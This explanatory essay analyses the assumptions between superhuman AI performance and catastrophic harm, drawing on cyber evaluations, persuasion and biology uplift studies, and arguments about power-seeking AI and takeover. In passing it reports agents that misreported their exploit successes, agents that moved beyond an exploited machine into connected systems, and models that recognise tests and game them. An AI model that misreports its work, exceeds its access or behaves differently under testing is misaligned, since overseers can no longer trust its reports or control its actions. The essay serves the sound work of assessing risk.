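# From superhuman task performance to catastrophic harm: the assumptions in between

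## What superhuman performance shows, and what a catastrophe argument must add

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some tasks better than any human. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, and during 2026 AI systems found hundreds of security flaws in widely used software. The claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or the world, is separate and far larger. A catastrophe is existential if it ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. An AI system can outperform people at a task without any person or machine ever using that ability against society, so an argument from superhuman performance to catastrophe needs further premises, or bridging assumptions. Much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns these assumptions, but public discussion often treats evidence of superhuman performance as most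 of the evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Superhuman compared with whom

Superhuman task performance means doing a specified task better than a specified human standard, so whether a system qualifies depends on the standard chosen. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents a scale proposed by Morris and colleagues. On this scale, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero are rated superhuman, but only as narrow systems, meaning ones that excel in a single domain. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a lower standard, the well-educated adult, and finds that current AI systems are narrower overall than such a person but far better at some specific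 tasks.

But people rarely work unaided. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that better technology and education keep raising what humans can do, so the human standard keeps changing. In the extreme case, people could match any machine at any task by building the machine and handing it the task. To avoid this problem, they fix the standard by requiring an artificial superintelligence to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

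The median adult is far less capable than that imaginary research field, and a system can outperform every individual while still losing to an organisation. The comparison with organisations is usually the one that matters for arguments about catastrophe, because large-scale harm would succeed only if software companies, health services and states failed to stop it, and they have AI systems of their own.

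AI systems already outperform individual humans on some tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects, though not yet general. The AI results they list from 2026 include a proof that solutions to one form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. A sceptic about catastrophe would do better to dispute one of the other premises.

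### Capability, affordance, propensity and power

Suppose a company connects a language model to its accounts department. The model's capability is what it can do when given a task, such as reading an invoice and preparing a correct payment. Its affordances are the access, tools, permissions and resources it has in that setting, especially the login to the company's bank account. Without the login, the model would have the same capability but couldn't move any money. Its propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it pays a suspicious invoice or checks with an employee first.

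Power is the ability to change the world, including other people's options, in line with an aim. A system that decides which firms in a country get credit has far more of it than a payments clerk, whether the clerk is a person or a program. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint on possible routes to disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write effective power as a function F(**c**, a, r, d, k; η). Here **c** is cognitive capabilities, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is delegated authority, k is coordination with other systems and institutions, and η is the environment and its controls. They do not specify the function or assume that more of any one factor means more risk. The notation is still a useful reminder that a higher test score changes only **c**.

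If the accounts model sends the month's wages to a fraudster, the staff suffer harm, but a catastrophe would require something like the payment system of an entire country failing and staying down until deliveries of food and medicine stopped. Self-driving cars have killed pedestrians, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini count such deaths as tragic but not catastrophic in *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. They think AI systems would probably need much more power to affect the world before they posed a catastrophic risk.

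Catastrophes also differ from one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies them by scope (how many people are affected) and severity (how badly they are affected). Existential catastrophes are at the extreme of both. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose for good any real influence over civilisation's future. Evidence that AI could cause mass disruption is not yet evidence that it could cause any of these three outcomes.

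### The short inference and the five bridging assumptions

Chess engines have beaten all human players for years without endangering anyone. This one counterexample is enough to invalidate the crudest argument for danger, that if an AI system outperforms us, it endangers us.

Restricting the inference to systems that beat people at nearly everything makes the conclusion more plausible, but it still does not follow. Such a system might lack access to anything important, have no tendency to do harm, or face defenders who run equally good systems. Genewein and colleagues note that even a system far beyond human level remains subject to physical limits and to limits on what any computation can achieve. The inference also leaves out the danger from less capable systems. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a fairly limited system can have serious consequences if enough people deploy it or if it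 is used in a critical role.

A catastrophe argument that starts from superhuman performance and runs through deliberate or goal-directed action needs something like the following five assumptions.

1. Performance carries over to the world. The system does under real conditions, with unfamiliar equipment and uncooperative people, roughly what it did in the test.
2. The ability brings power. Doing this task well, with the affordances the system has or can get, lets it or its user change what happens on a large scale.
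3. An AI system or a person directs the ability at harm. The system may be misaligned, pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend, or a person may choose the harm and use the system to bring it about.
4. Defences fail. Those who could prevent, interrupt or contain the attempt do not do so in time.
5. The damage is catastrophic. The harm reaches a whole society or the world and, for an existential catastrophe, nobody can ever undo it.

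Different assumptions need different kinds of evidence. A study comparing laboratory and field results can support the claim that performance carries over, but not the claim that anybody wants to do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. Breaking the chain at any step stops that route to catastrophe but leaves others, including a gradual handover of authority in which nobody attacks anyone.

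### How the argument developed

The statistician I. J. Good published an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good declares in the paper's first line that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning. He acknowledges the danger in a condition, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) quotes: the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even in this early version,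 docility is a separate premise from performance.

Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that such a system would be docile. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he combined this idea with two theses about goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not be kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals, so systems with different aims might all come into conflict with people.

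In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) found that authors had rarely written out the argument, and set it out themselves in numbered premises. They start from the premises that it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence, and that people may be unable to control such a system. Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean enough superiority for complete world domination, but Vold and Harris use it more loosely. Their other premises are that the system's goals are logically independent of its intelligence, and that it is likely to converge on subgoals that are bad for humans. They conclude that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. This alone is no reason to think that anyone will build such a system, or that disaster is likely if someone does.

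The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out a version with a stronger conclusion before listing her objections to it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Her outline has three parts:

- If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it unasked, and systems with some of it may come under pressure to become more consistent in pursuing their goals.
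- If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Useful goals that are also safe seem hard to find, dangerous goals that are useful for a while seem easy to find, and nobody knows a procedure for giving a system a specific goal.
- If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, either because they destroy humanity quickly or because they accumulate power and resources until they control the future.

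Compared with the five assumptions, this outline gives more space to whether an AI system would direct its abilities at something harmful, which takes up two of its three parts. The last part combines power, the failure of defences and the scale of the damage. By calling systems "superhuman", Grace assumes that their performance carries over, and does not ask how anyone would know that a system is superhuman outside a test. Grace also leaves out people with harmful intentions. Bales and colleagues set misuse aside too, but they ask why anyone would develop and deploy systems that posed such a risk, whereas Grace only considers what follows if someone does. Joseph Carlsmith went further and assigned probabilities to a similar series of steps.

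### A chess engine and a vulnerability finder

A chess engine satisfies the assumption about carry-over almost perfectly, because chess has the same rules in a living room as in the laboratory, and the engine wins in both. But the argument for catastrophe goes no further, because winning at chess gives very little power over anything else. Vold and Harris make the same point about AlphaZero, which they say has neither an advantage in a relevant domain nor sufficient means of changing the real world. An internet connection would not change this much, since the engine's outputs would still be chess moves.

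Wanting to win at chess does not automatically lead to wider ambitions. Grace remarks that a person who cares most about the timed game in front of them should not spend that time gathering resources to play better chess. A human can use a chess engine to do harm by cheating in a tournament, and tournament defences sometimes fail, but the resulting harm is a stolen prize.

Software that finds security flaws gets considerably further. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran a group of AI agents in mid-October 2026 on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs phones, cloud services and supercomputers. One set of agents picked out the roughly 7% of the code that matters for security and that users with few privileges can reach. Others searched that code and within 12 hours returned 2,308 possible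 flaws, of which triage agents reproduced 1,724 in isolated virtual machines. Another set wrote exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, and tested them on machines with the standard protections switched on. In total, 1,169 exploits gave an ordinary user root access, or full control of the machine. They relied on 948 distinct flaws, and the work cost about $1.2 million.

In a sample of 166 exploits, the researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to outside kernel specialists, which is some evidence of superhuman performance when the standard is the best human expert. But the figures come from the company that sells the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* describes the announcement as partly like marketing and notes that not all the flaws were new. A contest with a human team on the same code would be stronger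 evidence.

Whether the results carry over to real systems is less of a concern here than with most tests, because the agents attacked the real kernel. But their reports of their own success needed checking. In an early run they claimed 200 root exploits, and human reviewers found that 20 of these used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned.

The argument begins to weaken at the assumption about power. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* points out that the 948 flaws help only an attacker who can already run code on the machine. OpenAI also at first restricted the model, since named GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers. The need for existing access is specific to this kind of flaw and does not limit the ability in general. Anthropic, a rival developer, reports that its Claude Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a file server on another operating system, FreeBSD, that lets an attacker run code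 remotely without that access.

The ability to find software flaws can be directed toward harm, but this is far from automatic, since finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it. OpenAI sent reports and patches to the Linux maintainers. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes similar work in which the security firm Trail of Bits used AI models to search open-source projects for flaws similar to known ones. But SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's own agents used a Linux kernel flaw to gain root access to a machine and then moved through the systems connected to it. SecurityWeek knew of no other reports of attackers exploiting that flaw.

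The evidence on defences is mixed. When OpenAI finished its ten days of scanning and analysis, maintainers had already patched 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing patches for 43 more, leaving most unpatched. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saying in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". According to Google figures cited in the same article, monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year, and the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had risen similarly.

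To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would still need a way into a very large number of machines. The effects would also have to spread from computers to the services people depend on to live, and engineers would have to be unable to restore those services. The vulnerability finder therefore meets more of the assumptions in the argument for catastrophe than the chess engine does, but it does not establish these last ones.

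### Unsupported premises and false ones

The assumption about power is false for the chess engine, as anyone can see by inspecting its outputs. For the vulnerability finder, and even more for the general systems that Good and Bostrom had in mind, the later assumptions are currently undefended or only partly defended, but they may still be true. Grace notes that a gap in her sense is "not necessarily unfillable", and that she might think a gap can probably be filled without knowing what would fill it.

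Pointing out a gap therefore weakens the argument's support for its conclusion, but it does not show that AI is safe. That would take separate evidence, for instance that defences hold against a system of the relevant kind. A premise may also hold even if one reason for it is rejected. In the last part of Grace's outline, rapid destruction and gradual accumulation of power are alternatives, so someone who refutes the rapid version must still address the gradual one. The assumption about harmful direction can also be met in more than one way, since even a perfectly obedient system satisfies it if the wrong person gives the orders.

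## From a test result to an effect in the world

The first of the five assumptions, that test performance carries over to the world, is harder to grant than it looks, because most tests are less realistic than the search of the Linux kernel was. A model may answer written questions about laboratory work without anyone doing the experiment, or break into a practice network that nobody is monitoring for intruders.

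### What a score has to predict

Suppose a model outscores professional virologists on a written exam about laboratory problems. To conclude that a beginner with access to the model can now do a virologist's work, we must assume that the exam measures the ability that matters, a property known as construct validity. An exam that tests knowledge of the published literature has little construct validity if the work mostly depends on noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. We must also assume that the model is right often enough to get through a long procedure, where a mistake at any stage can ruin the result, and that someone can supply whatever the exam left out, such as equipment and manual skill. Exams in hacking or politics usually also leave out opponents, who respond to what the system does.

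Exams for people can be narrow because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can answer hard questions about virology can usually also count the dishes on a lab bench. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes AI abilities as "jagged". Leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. A superhuman score on a hard task is therefore weaker evidence of ability on related, easier tasks for an AI system than for a person.

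A test can also understate a model's abilities. If it allows only one attempt in a few minutes, the same model may be able to do more for a user who has a week.

### How errors add up over many steps

If a task has *n* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance of completing the whole task is *p*ⁿ. The results fall quickly as the chain gets longer:

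| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A score of 95% would be excellent on an exam, but a system that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 32-step task only 19% of the time. Small improvements in reliability at each step therefore have a large effect. Raising it from 95% to 99% increases the completion rate to 72%.

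Real tasks depart from this formula because some steps can be retried and some are harder than others. If the system can notice a failed step and try it once more, a step that works 90% of the time works 99% of the time, and the chance of finishing the 32-step task rises from about 3% to about 72%. But a second try is only possible if the first failure did no lasting damage, as when a programmer reruns code that crashed. A burglar who sets off the alarm has to leave. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a system that can never do one of the 32 steps will never finish, even if it does the other 31 perfectly.

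METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can manage, called the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given probability. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed experts on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. For OpenAI's o3 this was about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

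Succeeding half the time is not enough for many purposes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also plots the horizon at 80% for the same models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, then a record, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. If the risk of a mistake that ruins the task were constant for every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes. The measured figure is much lower, so the model must have failed at a fair number of short tasks while completing some very long ones, which means that a task's length is only a rough guide to whether the model will fail.

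The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% threshold does not test for reliable performance. This is a good objection if the question is whether a model can replace an engineer, but it is weaker for some kinds of harm. Someone who can make 60 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. High reliability matters most where a failed attempt sets the attacker back or exposes them.

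The tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of the differences. A computer can score every task automatically, no task involves cooperating or competing with others, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Steady improvement at well-specified software work is still evidence about software work, including the kind that finds security flaws, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will transform the economy or endanger people. But a plan to cause a catastrophe would run into adversaries, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences, which the tasks mostly lack. METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

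Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. It finds that horizons are much shorter on this messier work and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections of METR's trend implied. However, employees choose which jobs to give the models. If they give better models harder jobs, the measured success rate will stay low even as the models improve.

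### Persuading people in conversation

A test of persuasion can closely resemble real persuasion, because researchers can let a model talk to people and see whether they change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about a nonpolitical topic, and the researchers measured every effect against that group.

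The human side was strong. All 56 competitive debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically already held around 10,000 conversations, shifted opinion by 5.9 points less than the AI did.

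The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Among the laypeople and debaters in the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. This is good evidence that the AI is superhuman, by the standard of the best human experts, in text conversations between strangers.

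The AI's advantage probably came from writing more, and faster, than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The advantage therefore seems to require a setting where people will read long messages. None of these experiments tested conversations by phone or on a doorstep, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain there.

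People can also change their ratings without changing their actions, as earlier research had found, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

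The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months after the first.

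These results support the claim that models can out-argue people, but it would take much more evidence to show that models could control an electorate. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, and most voters have no reason to spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments. Someone trying to sway an election would have to reach large numbers of voters, close enough to polling day for the effect to last until they vote, while opponents with similar models argued back. Repeated conversations might produce a more lasting change, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work. They also note that persuaders the audience already knows and trusts may do better than the strangers in their study.

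### Beginners in a laboratory

By mid-2025, leading large language models (LLMs) were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of how to plan and troubleshoot experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

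Participants in both groups worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them safety training but no technical instruction, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what would be expected from the benchmark scores.

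The models may still have helped. The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. With only nine successes in total, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Most of the other measures suggest a benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference narrowly short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

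Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This ratio is a measure of uplift, which is how much an AI system raises someone's chance of success compared with working without it. The interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened their original plan, so it deserves less weight than the registered result.

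The participants' behaviour suggests some reasons why the models' written ability did not carry over to lab work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the skill comes from watching someone handle the equipment. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A beginner would struggle to notice these errors, while an expert could more easily discard the bad advice and use the rest. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

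The trial's participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. A beginner outside the trial would have to do these things as well.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a practice network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. It tests long chains of steps better than the usual hacking exercises, which check one skill at a time. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI estimates that the attack would take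 a person 20 hours, though an earlier AISI paper estimated 14.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising per-step reliability from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to raise the success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. But ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65% could plausibly have succeeded three times. There is clearer evidence of progress on a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never finished.

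AISI acknowledges that its simulated network has no active defenders and lacks defensive software that real companies often run. The model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alert, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that, once Mythos Preview has that access, it can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026 AISI noted that its practice networks still lacked these defences.

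The missing alerts matter because, on a network where nobody reacts, a model can fail at a step many times and carry on. Its measured success rate therefore includes successes that took several tries. Once a failed attempt can alert someone, the relevant figure is closer to the chance of getting each step right the first time. Nobody has published that figure for The Last Ones.

Some evidence comes from more realistic settings. The consultancy Booz Allen had models attack a defended network of a kind common in large companies, and judged their progress by network logs instead of the models' own reports. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, only Claude Mythos reached the end. AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own research platform and found real faults, including one that would have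 let an attacker impersonate other users. Skilled people worked alongside the models and already had legitimate access, so the exercise shows that the ability to find faults carries over to real systems, but not that a model could break in unaided and stay hidden.

### How tests can understate ability

All the gaps described so far make a system look more capable in a test than it would be in the world. Several others make it look less capable, and these are more dangerous when the concern is catastrophe, because they falsely reassure the tester.

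Testers often stop models too early. Models work in tokens, short pieces of text that they read or write, and a test usually limits how many a model may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by AISI staff, raised these limits far beyond the usual ones on seven benchmarks and let models submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million increased them by 11.9 points. Scores barely changed on a test of medical conversations and on the two software engineering tests, whose usual limits were already generous. It is hard to know without trying whether a higher limit will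 improve results on a given task.

Newer models reached higher scores with large budgets, and on FrontierMath the older ones stopped improving sooner. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate models more as they improve. On the practice network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with a limit of 100 million, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The paper notes that using the larger budget takes no particular technical skill.

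The gains that McFadyen and colleagues report depend on feedback. They credited a model if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of their main runs they told it whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with that information and 9.3 without it. The availability of such feedback outside tests varies by field. An attacker on a computer network often learns within seconds whether a step has worked, while someone growing cells may wait for days and still not know what went wrong. Tests with low budgets are therefore likely to underestimate ability more in software than in laboratory work.

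AISI's measurements of hacking ability show how quickly a cautious figure can become outdated. To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on a set of short exercises, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of exercise models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. METR has a similar problem with its own tasks, because a result near the top of a test is only a lower limit when the test has no harder items left. The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5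 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks available.

Testers may also leave out the tools that a real user would add. Booz Allen gave its models no supporting software, so as to measure what each could do alone. According to the headline of The Next Web's article, adding a cheap piece of such software erased the ranking. It is reasonable to test the models alone, but an attacker has no reason to work without supporting software.

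The biology trial has this limitation too, and its models are dated. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology-specific systems that make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the main sources of trouble in the trial. They also suggest that interfaces designed for beginners, or connections to automated laboratory equipment, could change the outcome. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have helped much. The researchers caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, which becomes more important with each new generation of models.

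Finally, a model's behaviour during a test can make the result misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Exploiting loopholes can inflate a score. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently may fail to display an ability it has, so that developers release the model without knowing about that ability.

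### From demonstrated ability to an estimate of risk

Even a perfect measurement of ability would leave most of the inputs to a risk estimate unknown. The biology trial is a useful example because it comes closer than most studies to providing a usable number. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimated that the AI group was 1.32 times as likely to succeed as the internet group, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the internet group's 6.6% success rate is the right baseline, a beginner with access to the models would have about an 8.7% chance of success, and plausibly anything from 4.5% to 15.5%. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 6.6% as exact when it is based on only five successes.

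To estimate the expected number of disasters from the trial's result, an analyst would have to multiply by the number of people who would try, and adjust for the work the trial left out and for the difference between a practice task and a weapon. The trial didn't measure how many people would try, and its participants had volunteered for a paid study, so they are a poor guide to people with harmful aims. An error of a factor of ten in any of these quantities would be far larger than the entire uncertainty about uplift.

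Bengio and colleagues call the resulting difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. Failure to rule out this risk is a defensible reason for caution, but it reflects the limits of the tests and is not an estimate of how likely such help is to succeed. The trial would not have ruled out meaningful help either, because its interval includes both no effect and a doubling.

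Records of actual misuse come from outside the laboratory, but they have gaps too. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited. They also cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in cyberattacks. Such reports can't be used to measure uplift without knowing how the same attackers would have fared without the tools, and there is no control group for that comparison.

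## From outperforming people to having power over them

Even if a system performs as well in the world as in its tests, an argument for catastrophe still needs the second assumption, that the ability brings power on a large scale. People who excel at something often gain little power from it, and some abilities are much more useful for gaining power than others.

### Which abilities matter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the abilities that would most help an AI system that set out to gain power, and calls them "cognitive superpowers" when the system is vastly better at them than people. The table follows the summary of this list in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, and adds what each ability depends on. Most of these dependencies come from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which considers what might hold back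 even a very capable system.

| Ability | What it could bring | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI systems | Further abilities | Computing power, data, time for experiments |
| Strategic planning | Plans that opponents fail to foresee or detect | Information about opponents, means to carry out the plan |
| Manipulating people | Allies, workers, political influence | Access to people who will listen |
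| Hacking | Money, secrets, computing power | How good the defences are at the time |
| Developing technology | Weapons, factories | Laboratories, workers, physical experiments |
| Making money | Anything that is for sale | A starting position, control over the proceeds |

Hacking and manipulation are unusual skills because a system can use them to gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents did this when they used a Linux flaw to reach connected machines. A system that can persuade an employee to reveal a password may not need to break into a server at all. Superhuman skill at pure mathematics gives a system no new access, so withholding access is a less dependable safeguard against a superhuman hacker than against a superhuman mathematician.

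Carlsmith makes the connection with power part of his definition of "advanced capabilities". A system has them if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones if together they almost fully automate the tasks.

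This may assume part of what has to be shown, depending on who is supposed to get the power. A general's talent for strategy brings power because the state has put an army under the general's command, and a retired officer with the same talent has no army. If Carlsmith means that these tasks bring power to the people who now do them, an AI system that outperforms those people may still lack power, as the retired officer does. If he means that they would bring power to anything that does them well, nobody can apply the label to a system without first showing that it would gain power, which is the point in dispute.

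This problem doesn't undermine Carlsmith's own argument, because he intends the definition as something closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and says it may include systems that would not be very threatening even in aggregate. His argument has a separate premise, with its own probability, about whether a system that seeks power would actually get it. It would be a mistake to classify a model as having advanced capabilities because it is superhuman at hacking, and then conclude, because the definition mentions power, that the model has been shown to have it.

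Carlsmith also admits that the tasks that bring power can change with society and technology. Skill at trading shares makes money partly because few people have it. If every bank can rent the same superhuman trading AI, none gains much advantage over the others.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument that superior intelligence brings power is an analogy with other species. Humans are weaker than chimpanzees but control their fate, and according to the argument, this is because humans are more intelligent. If we build something more intelligent than ourselves, it may control our fate.

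Carlsmith considers the analogy suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats. Humans look like the exception among species, so their case shows that a large difference in intelligence can come with a large difference in power, but not that it usually does.

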